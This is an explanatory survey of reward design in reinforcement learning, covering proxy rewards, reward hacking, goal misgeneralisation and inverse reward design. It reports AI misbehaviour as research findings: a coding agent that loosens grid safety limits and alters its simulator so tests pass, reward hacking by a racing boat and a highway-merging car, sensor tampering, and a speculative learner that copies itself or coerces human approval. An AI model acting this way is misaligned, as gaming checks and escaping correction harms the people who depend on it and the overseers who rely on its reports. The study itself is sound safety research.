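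Researchers draw different conclusions from these results. *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, by Skalse and Abate, rejects the hypothesis because no single Markov reward can express some tasks that involve several objectives, risk aversion, or what the learner could do as well as what it does. Bowling and colleagues specify which preferences the hypothesis holds for, without accepting or rejecting it. The two papers are mathematically consistent but differ on whether a purpose that breaks an axiom still counts as a goal in Sutton's sense. The advice in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is more useful to a designer. It recommends asking whether the goal should obey all five axioms, because writing a Markov reward forces it to.

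### Giving the reward a memory

If preferences satisfy the first four axioms but not the fifth, a reward can still express them by depending on the history. Bowling and colleagues give the formula. After history h, step t earns

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

At each step, the learner's reward is the change in the history's score. These changes add up to the score of the whole history because the intermediate scores cancel, as they did in potential-based shaping.

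Computing this reward requires storing the entire history, and the learner needs the same information to predict its reward. In the two-room example, there are 2²⁰ possible sequences of colours after 20 visits, or about a million, instead of the original two states. A learner with a table of estimates would rarely see the same entry twice.

A short summary of the history is often enough. Alice needs only the last colour. If she adds it to the state and gives a reward of 1 whenever the new colour differs from the last, red-blue and blue-red both earn 1 on every visit after the first, while red-red and blue-blue earn nothing. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, also treats the linear-programming test as a way to find out that a state description leaves out something the task depends on.

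Many researchers now write this kind of memory as a *reward machine*, according to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025). A reward machine is a small set of conditions, such as "the last light was red", with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. It works when a fixed number of conditions captures everything relevant. An average needs only a running sum and a count, but *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) points out that no fixed-size accumulator can compute a median in a single pass.

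The running total is a particularly useful summary. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add it to the state and call it the *stock*. Suppose the designer wants a learner to finish a game with as close to 10 points as possible. Without discounting, the designer can score a total x as f(x) = −|x − 10| and reward each step with the change in f. A learner with 7 points that gains 2 more earns a reward of 2 for moving two points closer. If it then gains 4, it overshoots to 13 and earns −2. The reward has to depend on the total because more points help only until the learner reaches 10.

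### When memory is not enough

Some objectives have no equivalent reward even with the running total in the state. Ávila Pires and colleagues consider objectives that score the whole distribution of a policy's returns instead of their average. They prove that a reward can reproduce such an objective only if the objective is the expected value of some function f of the return. With discounting, the objective must also rank return distributions the same way when every return shrinks by the same factor.

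One objective that cannot be written as a reward treats any chance of a negative return as equally unacceptable. It gives a policy 1 if its return is certain to be at least 0, and 0 otherwise. A certain gain scores 1, while a certain loss and a coin toss between the two both score 0. But if a function f of the return is higher for the gain than for the loss, its expected value for the coin toss is halfway between them, which ranks the toss above the loss.

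A learner can still pursue this objective. *Distributional dynamic programming*, the planning method in the paper's title, tracks every return a policy might get and how likely each is. It can optimise the objective directly if runs have a maximum length and there is no discounting.

A reward could also serve this objective if the learner is perfect. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 at the end of any run whose total is at least 0. The learner then maximises its chance of avoiding a loss. If some policy always avoids a loss, the learner finds one that does. If none does, every policy scores 0 under the objective, so any choice is equally good. The reward does not rank all policies as the objective does, but it still leads to one that the designer rates highest, much as rewarding red-blue did in the two rooms.

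A designer can also express more objectives by using several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that never act at random, some list of Markov rewards can describe it. In the two rooms, Alice could count red and blue lights separately and require each colour on at least 40% of visits. Red-blue and blue-red would pass, and red-red and blue-blue would fail. But a robot that tossed a coin on every visit would also pass in the long run, even though its lights would match about half the time.

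### What the designer can still do

Markov rewards remain popular largely because they suit efficient algorithms. With a Markov reward, a planner can use the Bellman equation to compute values one state at a time. Abel and Ho compare ways of writing goals to languages, which differ in what they can express and how easy they are to compute with.

In the optimal reward problem, the designer's objective U can express more than the learner's reward. The designer can look back over a finished run, so U can depend on its median reward, its final total or whether the lights differed. The learner's reward must be given step by step and can use only information that has been stored. Alice can therefore score a run 1 if the rooms had different colours and 0 otherwise, then search among ordinary Markov rewards. Rewarding red in A and blue in B gets the top score, even though no Markov reward expresses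 her task.

Sorg's definition ranks rewards by the *expected* value of U, so it assumes that the designer's preferences obey the first four axioms. This excludes objectives such as a limit on average risk or a rule that any chance of a loss is unacceptable. The designer can accommodate these by replacing the expected value with another statistic of the runs and choosing the reward that does best on it.

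That may take many more runs. A learner that makes a loss once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 test runs without one. For each candidate reward, the designer would need about 3,000 runs without a loss to be 95% confident that losses occur less than once in 1,000 runs.

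## What happens when the reward is only a stand-in for the objective?

So far the designer has usually been able to score a finished run, for example by counting worms or steps, to tell whether changing the reward had helped. Many designers have no such score. A video site may want satisfied viewers, but satisfaction is hard to measure, so its engineers reward the recommendation program for watch time. Watch time is then a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for an objective the designer cannot state or measure exactly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites evidence that YouTube harmed user satisfaction by relying too heavily on watch time.

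In the optimal reward problem, the designer also gives the learner a reward that differs from the objective, but does so on purpose and keeps the change only if the learner's behaviour scores better on the objective. With a proxy, the difference is unwanted, and the designer cannot reliably tell how much worse it makes the learner's behaviour.

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the proxy reward but lowers the objective or fails to serve it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a well-known case in 2016. A program playing a boat-racing game earned points by circling a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, but it lost every race.

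Pan and colleagues use road traffic to illustrate three ways a proxy can go wrong. A designer can choose the right measures but weight them badly, for example by penalising harsh acceleration too little. The designer can measure the wrong thing, such as average speed when the aim is short journeys. Or the measure can cover too little, as when a city monitors speed only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

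### When two rewards can come apart

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a policy could improve by the proxy and get worse by the objective. Write J_P(π) for the expected return of policy π under the proxy and J_O(π) for its expected return under the objective. The two rewards are *hackable* if the policies open to the learner include some π and π′ with

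J_P(π) > J_P(π′) and J_O(π) < J_O(π′)

If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the designer. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the designer. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It ignores the kitchen, but the kitchen is worth only 1, which is too little to reverse the designer's ranking of any two outcomes.

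That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans each room with probability 0.5. Raising the probability to 0.6 for the attic and lowering it to 0.3 for the kitchen increases expected proxy return by 0.1 but reduces expected objective return by 0.1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this is possible in every finite environment. Over all stochastic policies, two rewards are hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains this geometrically. A policy that takes every action with some probability can change slightly in any direction, and each reward's return rises fastest in one of those directions. If the two rewards' directions differ, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, as with the attic and the kitchen. If the directions are the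 same at every such policy, the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

It doesn't help to consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction.

A finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment, does help, because for almost any such list every objective has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The designer can find one by gradually changing the objective and stopping as soon as two policies that it ranked differently tie. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, cleaning the attic and bedroom (2.5) beats cleaning the kitchen (2). Raising the kitchen's reward to 2.5 produces a tie without reversing anything, while raising it to 3 reverses the order. The theorem fails when the policies' visit counts all lie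 on a single line, because a reward can then rank the policies only in one order or its reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds this exception to the original statement.

Most modern learners get no protection from the finite case, because a neural network that outputs probabilities can change its policy by tiny amounts.

But a hackable proxy can still be a good one. The definition counts reversals of any size, even those involving policies no learner would find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Such a policy might exist, and it would make the dishwashing reward hackable if it left the dishes dirty, but a designer doesn't need to worry about it.

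The cell-number reward in the corridor is hackable too, because going back and forth between cells 1 and 2 earns more than finishing. It was still the best reward for the planner that looked one step ahead. Whether hacking happens depends on which policies the learner reaches.

### Why the learner cannot correct the proxy alone

The learner might be able to treat its reward as evidence about the objective and allow for mistakes, but only if it assumes something about what the mistakes look like, as Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*.

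Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a learner observes exactly the same rewards in two possible worlds. The true reward of each state is some number r in the first world and 1 − r in the second. The learner cannot tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and any increase in its true reward in one world is matched by an equal decrease in the other. In the worse of the two worlds, its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

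In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot might suspect that this reward is false and bake cakes instead, but as far as it can tell, the reward for baking cakes could be the false one.

Real errors are seldom this unrestricted, but Everitt and colleagues also show that a learner can do almost as badly when only a few states give false readings and it tries to allow for them. After visiting every state, it settles on the one whose reading seems the best sign of high true reward, and it cannot tell from its observations that this reading is false. It needs information from outside the reward, such as the actions of a person who knows the objective or an account of how the designer chose the proxy. Inverse reward design, covered in the next section, uses the latter.

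### More capable learners and flawed rewards

The planning-depth experiments showed that a more capable learner needs less help from reward design. But when the reward is only a proxy for the objective, extra capability can make the outcome worse.

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest at least 100 times as big as the smallest. For five of the nine proxies, the objective return fell as the networks grew, and for four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size.

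In one traffic task, the program controlled a car joining a highway. The objective was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the on-ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

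Riverraid went the other way. The proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the objective was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so better play served both. (Some networks did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.)

The corridor shows how both findings can be true. Planners that looked further ahead finished sooner when their reward was the objective, but when it was the cell numbers, the planner that looked furthest ahead never finished. Looking further ahead makes a planner better at maximising whatever reward it has, which helps the designer only as long as more reward means a better result.

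The nine proxies are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show how often capability makes things worse. Which reward counts as the flawed one can also depend on the researcher's choice. In their insulin task, Pan and colleagues used the cost of treatment as the objective and the patient's health risk as the proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same kind of simulation with health as the objective and a proxy that favoured saving money on insulin.

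Laidlaw and colleagues also trained learners on proxy rewards in tasks involving traffic, a pandemic, a small grid and a language model. In every case, a learner that simply maximised the proxy did worse on the objective than an ordinary policy that had not been optimised for the proxy. They didn't vary the size of the network, so the results confirm that such proxies fail under optimisation but don't show whether larger learners exploit them more.

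### How much would a designer have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers the extreme case of a learner that knows its environment perfectly and always finds the policy that maximises the proxy. The proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning that it depends only on the outcome, not on how the learner brought it about. The designer chooses the proxy in advance, without knowing which outcomes the learner will be able to reach.

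Their definition of catastrophe starts from a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. This illustrates the baseline V₀, the best expected score the designer can get from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the objective. A perfectly capable robot would be dangerous if it maximised an arbitrary reward, such as the output of an untrained network that takes camera images as input. It would rearrange the world to produce whatever images scored highest, and people would probably not survive. Maximising an arbitrary reward therefore gives the designer a much lower score than V₀. A result is catastrophic if its score is below a threshold s, set somewhere between these two scores.

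The theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that a proxy must contain if maximising it is to keep the expected score at s or above:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × [ s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q)) ]

Here q is the average score from the best arbitrary reward plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has an average chance, across the environments a capable learner might face, that the learner could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages.

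If s is 0.5 and q is 0.001, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A yes-or-no judgement supplies at most one bit, so a designer who taught the learner through such judgements would need at least 4 billion. The number is so large because the designer doesn't know which good outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify about 1/p good outcomes for the learner to have a good chance of reaching one.

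In Marklund and colleagues' main example, a coding program manages a power grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. (A later section covers similar reports of coding agents that edit their own tests.) Designers can rule out any failure they think of, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to list beforehand.

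The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about another, even if the two are almost identical. People and neural networks both generalise, so this is a strong assumption. A second theorem relaxes it by sorting outcomes into groups, with rewards equal within a group and independent between groups. In this version, p is the chance of reaching a group.

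Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny, but they assume that either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. Without that assumption, p could be large. If one group contained every way a house can end up clean with nobody hurt, a capable learner could reach at least one of those outcomes in almost any environment. Then p would be close to 1, and the bound in the numerical example would shrink to about 4 bits.

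The paper also proves that, however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some limit on optimisation together give a better expected score than V₀. This holds provided that policies which look equally good in advance can turn out to differ. The result is an existence proof, so it doesn't specify where to set the limit. The paper also leaves open what happens with systems that stop learning before release, as many do, since these no longer explicitly maximise a fixed reward.

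### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers choose a proxy because it tracks the objective for the behaviour they have in mind. Average speed is a good sign of smooth traffic when people drive normally, but not when a car parks on the on-ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore judge a proxy by its correlation r with the objective under a trusted policy, such as ordinary human driving. They define reward hacking as when a learner that optimises the proxy does worse on the objective than the trusted policy.

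Correlation alone gives little protection. Pan and colleagues found hacking even where proxy and objective were strongly correlated. Laidlaw and colleagues add a limit on how far the learner may move from the trusted policy, and prove that

Δ_O/σ_O ≥ (1/r) [ Δ_P/σ_P − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Δ_O and Δ_P are the learner's gains over the trusted policy in average objective reward and average proxy reward. σ_O and σ_P are the standard deviations of those rewards under the trusted policy. The last term measures how differently the two policies spend their time:

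χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1

where μ(s, a) is the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that the learner spends taking action a in state s, and μ₀(s, a) is the same share for the trusted policy. If the shares are identical, χ² is 0.

The bound comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows the objective and an error uncorrelated with it. The learner can raise its proxy reward by seeking out either part. χ² limits how far the average error can rise, so any proxy gain beyond what the error can contribute must come from the objective. For example, with r = 0.8, a proxy gain of half a standard deviation and χ² = 0.25, the bound is (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.25, so the objective reward has risen by at least a quarter of a standard deviation. If χ² is 1 instead, the bound is −0.125 and the designer can no longer be sure of any improvement.

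Developers who train language models already penalise departures from a trusted model, usually with KL divergence, which responds more weakly than χ² divergence to behaviour that is rare in the trusted model. If the trusted model does something 0.1% of the time and the learner does it 10% of the time, this adds 10 to the χ² divergence but only about 0.46 to the KL divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare the states that the learner's policy and the trusted policy reach, as well as the actions they take, because similar actions can lead to very different states. In the insulin task, a learner that gives slightly less insulin than the trusted policy each time takes nearly the same actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

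| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions (KL) | Penalty on states and actions (χ²) | Objective as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
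| Small grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

*Median objective return over five runs; higher is better. For the language model, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing states and actions.*

The χ² penalty prevented hacking in all five tasks, and in the small grid the penalized learner scored higher than a learner whose reward was the objective itself. Presumably staying near a sensible policy made the task easier to learn, which is the kind of benefit a designer seeks in the optimal reward problem.

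These results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the strength that gave the highest objective return. A designer who has only the proxy couldn't choose the strength this way. The theorem suggests a value, σ_P√(1 − r²), but estimating r also requires some measurements of the objective. Caution can also limit improvement, as in the pandemic row, where the learner ended up much closer to the trusted policy than to what was achievable.

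### Other ways to limit optimisation

Everitt and colleagues also consider *quantilisation*, an idea from Jessica Taylor, in which the learner chooses at random among options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. Suppose 100 states have high readings and two of those readings are false. If the highest reading is false, a learner that maximises will go to that state every time, while one that picks at random among the 100 will go to a state with a false reading 2% of the time.

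This method protects the designer only if truly good states far outnumber those with false readings. The protection also weakens with repetition, since a learner that makes 100 independent picks has an 87% chance of hitting at least one false reading. Everitt and colleagues explain the method for environments where the learner can stay in any state it chooses, which they say is rarely possible outside toy problems.

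A designer can also limit how far ahead the learner plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out a safe limit for a related problem, in which the reward is right but the learner's model of the environment is slightly wrong. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions for any action, measured as the total probability it puts in the wrong place, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model and reality can never disagree about which of two policies is better by more than ε each if

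1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

With δ at 0.001 and γ at 0.9, this allows disagreements of about 0.1 when the highest possible return is 10. With γ at 0.99, it allows disagreements of about 10 when the highest possible return is 100. The proof doesn't cover errors in the reward, though a short horizon protected the designer from the cell-number reward in the corridor.

The simplest way to limit how far a learner optimizes a proxy reward is to stop training early. When a learner hacks its reward, the objective return often rises with the proxy return at first, then drops while the proxy return keeps rising. The best time to stop is just before the drop, but the designer can't identify that point from the proxy return.

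Pan and colleagues tried to detect the drop by measuring how differently a new policy acts from a trusted one. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Each detector reached 88% or 89% on its best task but scored below 60% on at least one other. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before anyone relies on it. That validation requires a way to judge behaviour other than the proxy.

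### What does the trained learner pursue?

A learner can also go wrong when its reward was right throughout training. Suppose a designer trains a neural network in the corridor, with a flag in cell 3, and rewards it only for reaching the flag. Going right and going to the flag are the same behaviour there, so both earn the same reward. If the designer later starts the network in the middle of a longer corridor with the flag at the left end, a network that has learned to go right will move away from the flag.

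In *goal misgeneralisation*, a learner remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what the designer was rewarding. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites work by Langosco and colleagues on learners that earned high reward in training and then pursued unintended objectives.

The blog post *Reward Function Design* explains how this can happen in a learner that plans with learned values. The learner compares plans by their estimated value, because the reward arrives only after it acts. Training brings these estimates close to the reward in familiar situations, but they may be far off for a new kind of plan. The reward corrects the estimate only after the learner has carried out the plan. That may be too late if the learner has copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward.

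In the post's clearest example, many people refuse to try an addictive drug, even though taking it would be rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so bring their reward into line with what they value. These choices are sensible for the person, but a learner that acted this way would be hard to predict for a designer who had relied on the reward to determine its behaviour.

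Alex Turner made a more general argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the policy-gradient methods described earlier, the reward is a number in the update rule that makes the preceding actions more or less likely. The network need not represent that number. Turner concludes that designers shouldn't expect a trained network to seek reward for its own sake. It may instead come to seek whatever led to reward in training, such as flags, and never try to tamper with the program that records its reward.

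The argument applies less well to some learners than to others. Sorg's planners calculate the reward of each possible future before they act, so they do try to maximise reward itself. Further training may also bring a network's aims closer to its reward. *Reward Function Design* warns that continued updates can make a learner's motivations fit the reward too well, including its errors. If human approval is part of the reward, for instance, the learner might force people to approve. Stopping the updates sooner leaves the learner with aims that fit only the situations it has met. The post offers no solution to this dilemma, and its argument is based on a hypothetical brain-like AI, without experiments.

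Reward hacking doesn't depend on whether a learner's network can be said to want reward, which is disputed. The car that stopped on the on-ramp raised the average speed either way.

The optimal reward problem is neutral on the question because it scores a reward only by the histories the learner produces. In the original corridor, a network that goes right and a network that goes to the flag produce the same histories, so the rewards used to train them get the same score. The designer could distinguish the two networks by including corridors with the flag on the left, since Singh, Lewis and Barto's version of the problem averages over a distribution of environments. But if a network's aim doesn't affect its histories in any of those environments, it doesn't affect the score, even if it would matter a great deal elsewhere.

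## Can a learner infer the objective behind its reward?

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a learner that treats its reward as evidence about the objective. The learner assumes that the designer chose the reward to work well in a particular training environment. The reward is then good evidence about what the designer wants in situations like those in training, but poor evidence about what the designer wants in other situations.

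*Inverse reward design* reverses the optimal reward problem. The learner infers the designer's objective from the reward, the training environment and knowledge of how a learner would behave there under any reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the reward to differ from the objective because designers make mistakes rather than because the learner is limited.

### From a stated reward to likely objectives

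Suppose that every reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells a robot crosses. If a run has feature totals φ, its return under weights w is w·φ. Let w̃ be the weights the designer states, and φ̃ the average feature totals when the learner follows them in training. If the true weights are w, the probability of stating w̃ is

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

A stated reward is thus exponentially more probable the better its behaviour scores on the true objective. β sets how good the designer is at choosing. At 0 the designer picks at random, and at high values the designer nearly always picks the best reward. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have stated. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each objective:

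P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is how probable the learner thought w was beforehand.

For example, suppose a robot can reach its target by crossing either four cells of dirt or two cells of grass. The designer states a reward of −1 per dirt cell and −3 per grass cell, so the robot takes the dirt route. Suppose also that β is 1 and that the designer could have chosen only one other reward, which would have sent the robot over the grass. There are two candidate objectives. One matches the stated reward, and the other gives −1 per cell on either terrain. Both score the dirt route at −4, so exp(β w·φ̃) alone can't distinguish them.

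Z(w) distinguishes the two objectives because it includes the alternative's score. Under the first objective, the grass route scores −6, so the designer would state this reward with probability e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.88. Under the second, the grass route scores −2 and the probability is 0.12. If the learner initially thought the two objectives equally likely, it is now 88% sure of the first, in which the designer minds grass.

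Z(w) is easy to compute with two possible rewards, but a real designer could write infinitely many, and each one adds a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first samples a limited number of alternative rewards. The second compares the behaviour with all possible runs instead of all possible rewards, as if the designer had demonstrated the behaviour β times.

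### What the learner does about lava

Now the robot meets lava, which the designer forgot, so its stated weight is 0. No run in the training environment touches lava. The lava weight therefore changes neither w·φ̃ nor Z(w), and the learner's beliefs about it stay where they started. Suppose it considers −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. The short way to the target crosses one dirt cell and one lava cell, and a detour crosses five dirt cells:

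| Route | Lava at −10 | Lava at 0 | Lava at 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −11 | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| Detour | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

*Return from each route, leaving out the reward for the target, which is the same for both.*

A robot that takes its reward literally drives through the lava. So does one that maximises the average over the possible rewards, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case, where the lava route scores −11 and the detour −5, so it takes the detour. They acknowledge that this robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will work better.

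The experiments tested the method in small grids, with four versions of the problem. In the first, lava appeared only in the test. In the second, the robot had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but in the test, lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The last two versions gave the robot 50 numbers describing each cell and no label for lava. In one, the designer's reward was based directly on those numbers, and in the other, on the output of a program that sorted cells into dirt, grass and target.

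The inferring robot entered lava less often than the literal one in the first two versions, and it avoided lava about as successfully as in those versions when the reward used the numbers directly. The sorting program made the task much harder for every method, because it could mistake lava for the target before the robot evaluated the cell.

No person wrote a reward for these tests. The experimenters drew rewards at random in the first two versions and fixed the values in the others. They also chose the planning method by comparing several on the first two versions. The likelihood treats a designer's mistakes as random, but Booth and colleagues' experts made a systematic mistake by valuing each situation by itself.

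A designer who later thinks of lava can add a second training environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines these rewards as independent evidence about the objective. The designer then doesn't have to find one reward that works in every environment.

### Other kinds of evidence

A stated reward is only one thing a learner can learn from. Each of the alternatives depends on its own assumption about people:

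| Method | Evidence | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | A stated reward | Chooses rewards that work well in training |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | Acts optimally, or takes better actions more often |
| Reward model | Choices between two results | Picks the better one more often as the gap widens |
| Cooperative game | Actions during a shared task | Knows the objective and acts on it in a way the machine can model |

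*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that explains someone's behaviour. It usually models the person as *noisily rational*, which means that the person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards.

Many rewards explain the same behaviour, including any that differ only by potential-based shaping. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a trivial reward always fits perfectly, namely the logarithm of how often the person takes each action. If someone in the corridor goes right 90% of the time, the reward is −0.11 for going right and −2.30 for going left. This reward wrongly predicts that the person will keep going right after the goal moves to the left. Watching the person in both versions of the corridor would expose the mistake. The same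 paper cites a 2021 proof that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

A *reward model* learns from comparisons. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers result A to result B with probability

exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the person picks A 73% of the time. Adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing, so comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that comparisons reveal those differences only for the kinds of results people have compared. A later section covers reward models in language-model training.

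In a *cooperative game*, also called an assistance game, the person and the machine act together and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that this gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to solve such games with exponentially less computation and without assuming that the person is rational.

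The machine still needs a model of the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the machine should infer from one action depends on the person's whole policy. For example, a row of blocks marks the edge of a house if the builder always starts with the outline, but it might be part of the floor if the builder starts with the floor.

### Can behaviour separate preferences from mistakes?

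Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot infer what someone wants from any amount of their behaviour unless it already assumes something about how they make mistakes. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. The learner can observe only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

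Every reward is compatible with π, because for any reward, some planner produces π. Someone who always walks right along the corridor may want to reach cell 3 and plan well, want to stay in cell 0 and always choose the worst action for it, or want nothing and walk right regardless. More observation won't show which explanation is right, because all three still fit when the learner knows what the person would do in every state, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

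Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes R and p. Any correct description must contain enough information to produce π, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. But "this person wants nothing and follows π" is only slightly longer, so it is among the simplest explanations. Reversing the sign of R and making the planner minimise instead of maximise also adds very little length, so an explanation that uses the person's true objective is about as simple as one that uses its opposite.

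The explanation people would accept is probably longer, since it has to specify their biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay for goods, and seems to affect chocolate more than wine. This last step is an argument, not a proof, and the whole result depends on using a reasonable programming language. But the sign reversal alone shows that simplicity can't identify the objective.

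Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are plausible and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

### Which assumptions are enough?

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) accept the proof and ask how little a learner could assume. They assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the person is close to optimal, or that the learner knows the person's objective in some of the tasks and can study how the person plans there.

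They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator, including overconfident and short-sighted ones, in 14-by-14 grids and trained a neural network to imitate how each one planned. They scored each inferred objective by how much of the available reward an optimal planner would collect by pursuing it.

| What the learner assumed | Reward collected |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67% |
| The demonstrator is noisily rational | 80% |
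| Nothing about the bias, but some objectives known | 90% |
| The demonstrator is close to optimal, with the details learned | 86% |
| Only that planning is the same across tasks | 3% |

*Average over twelve simulated demonstrators.*

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's objection in practice. Shah and colleagues were cautious about the rows above it because the network planned inexactly. When the demonstrator was optimal, exact planning gave 98%, compared with 87% for a network that learned from known objectives. But the exact planner also assumed an optimal demonstrator, and it fell to 9% when the demonstrator was noisily rational.

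A wrong assumption about a person can cause harm as well as waste evidence. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the student is impatient might infer that the student loves writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that a learner that is wrong about a person's options can, in the extreme case, infer the opposite of the true reward.

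Does a slightly wrong model of the person do only slight damage? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it can do a great deal if the person's behaviour deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the data. They consider this unlikely and give a condition that rules it out. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as some reward rises must not become attractive again as that reward rises further. Then

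average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

where KL divergence measures the model's error and c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the reward. Halving the model's error halves the bound. Their tests in grids and a lunar-landing game, some with data from real people, support this. However, the proof assumes that exactly one reward fits the data best, so it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann.

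Mistakes can even be informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference to a learner that knows they are optimistic.

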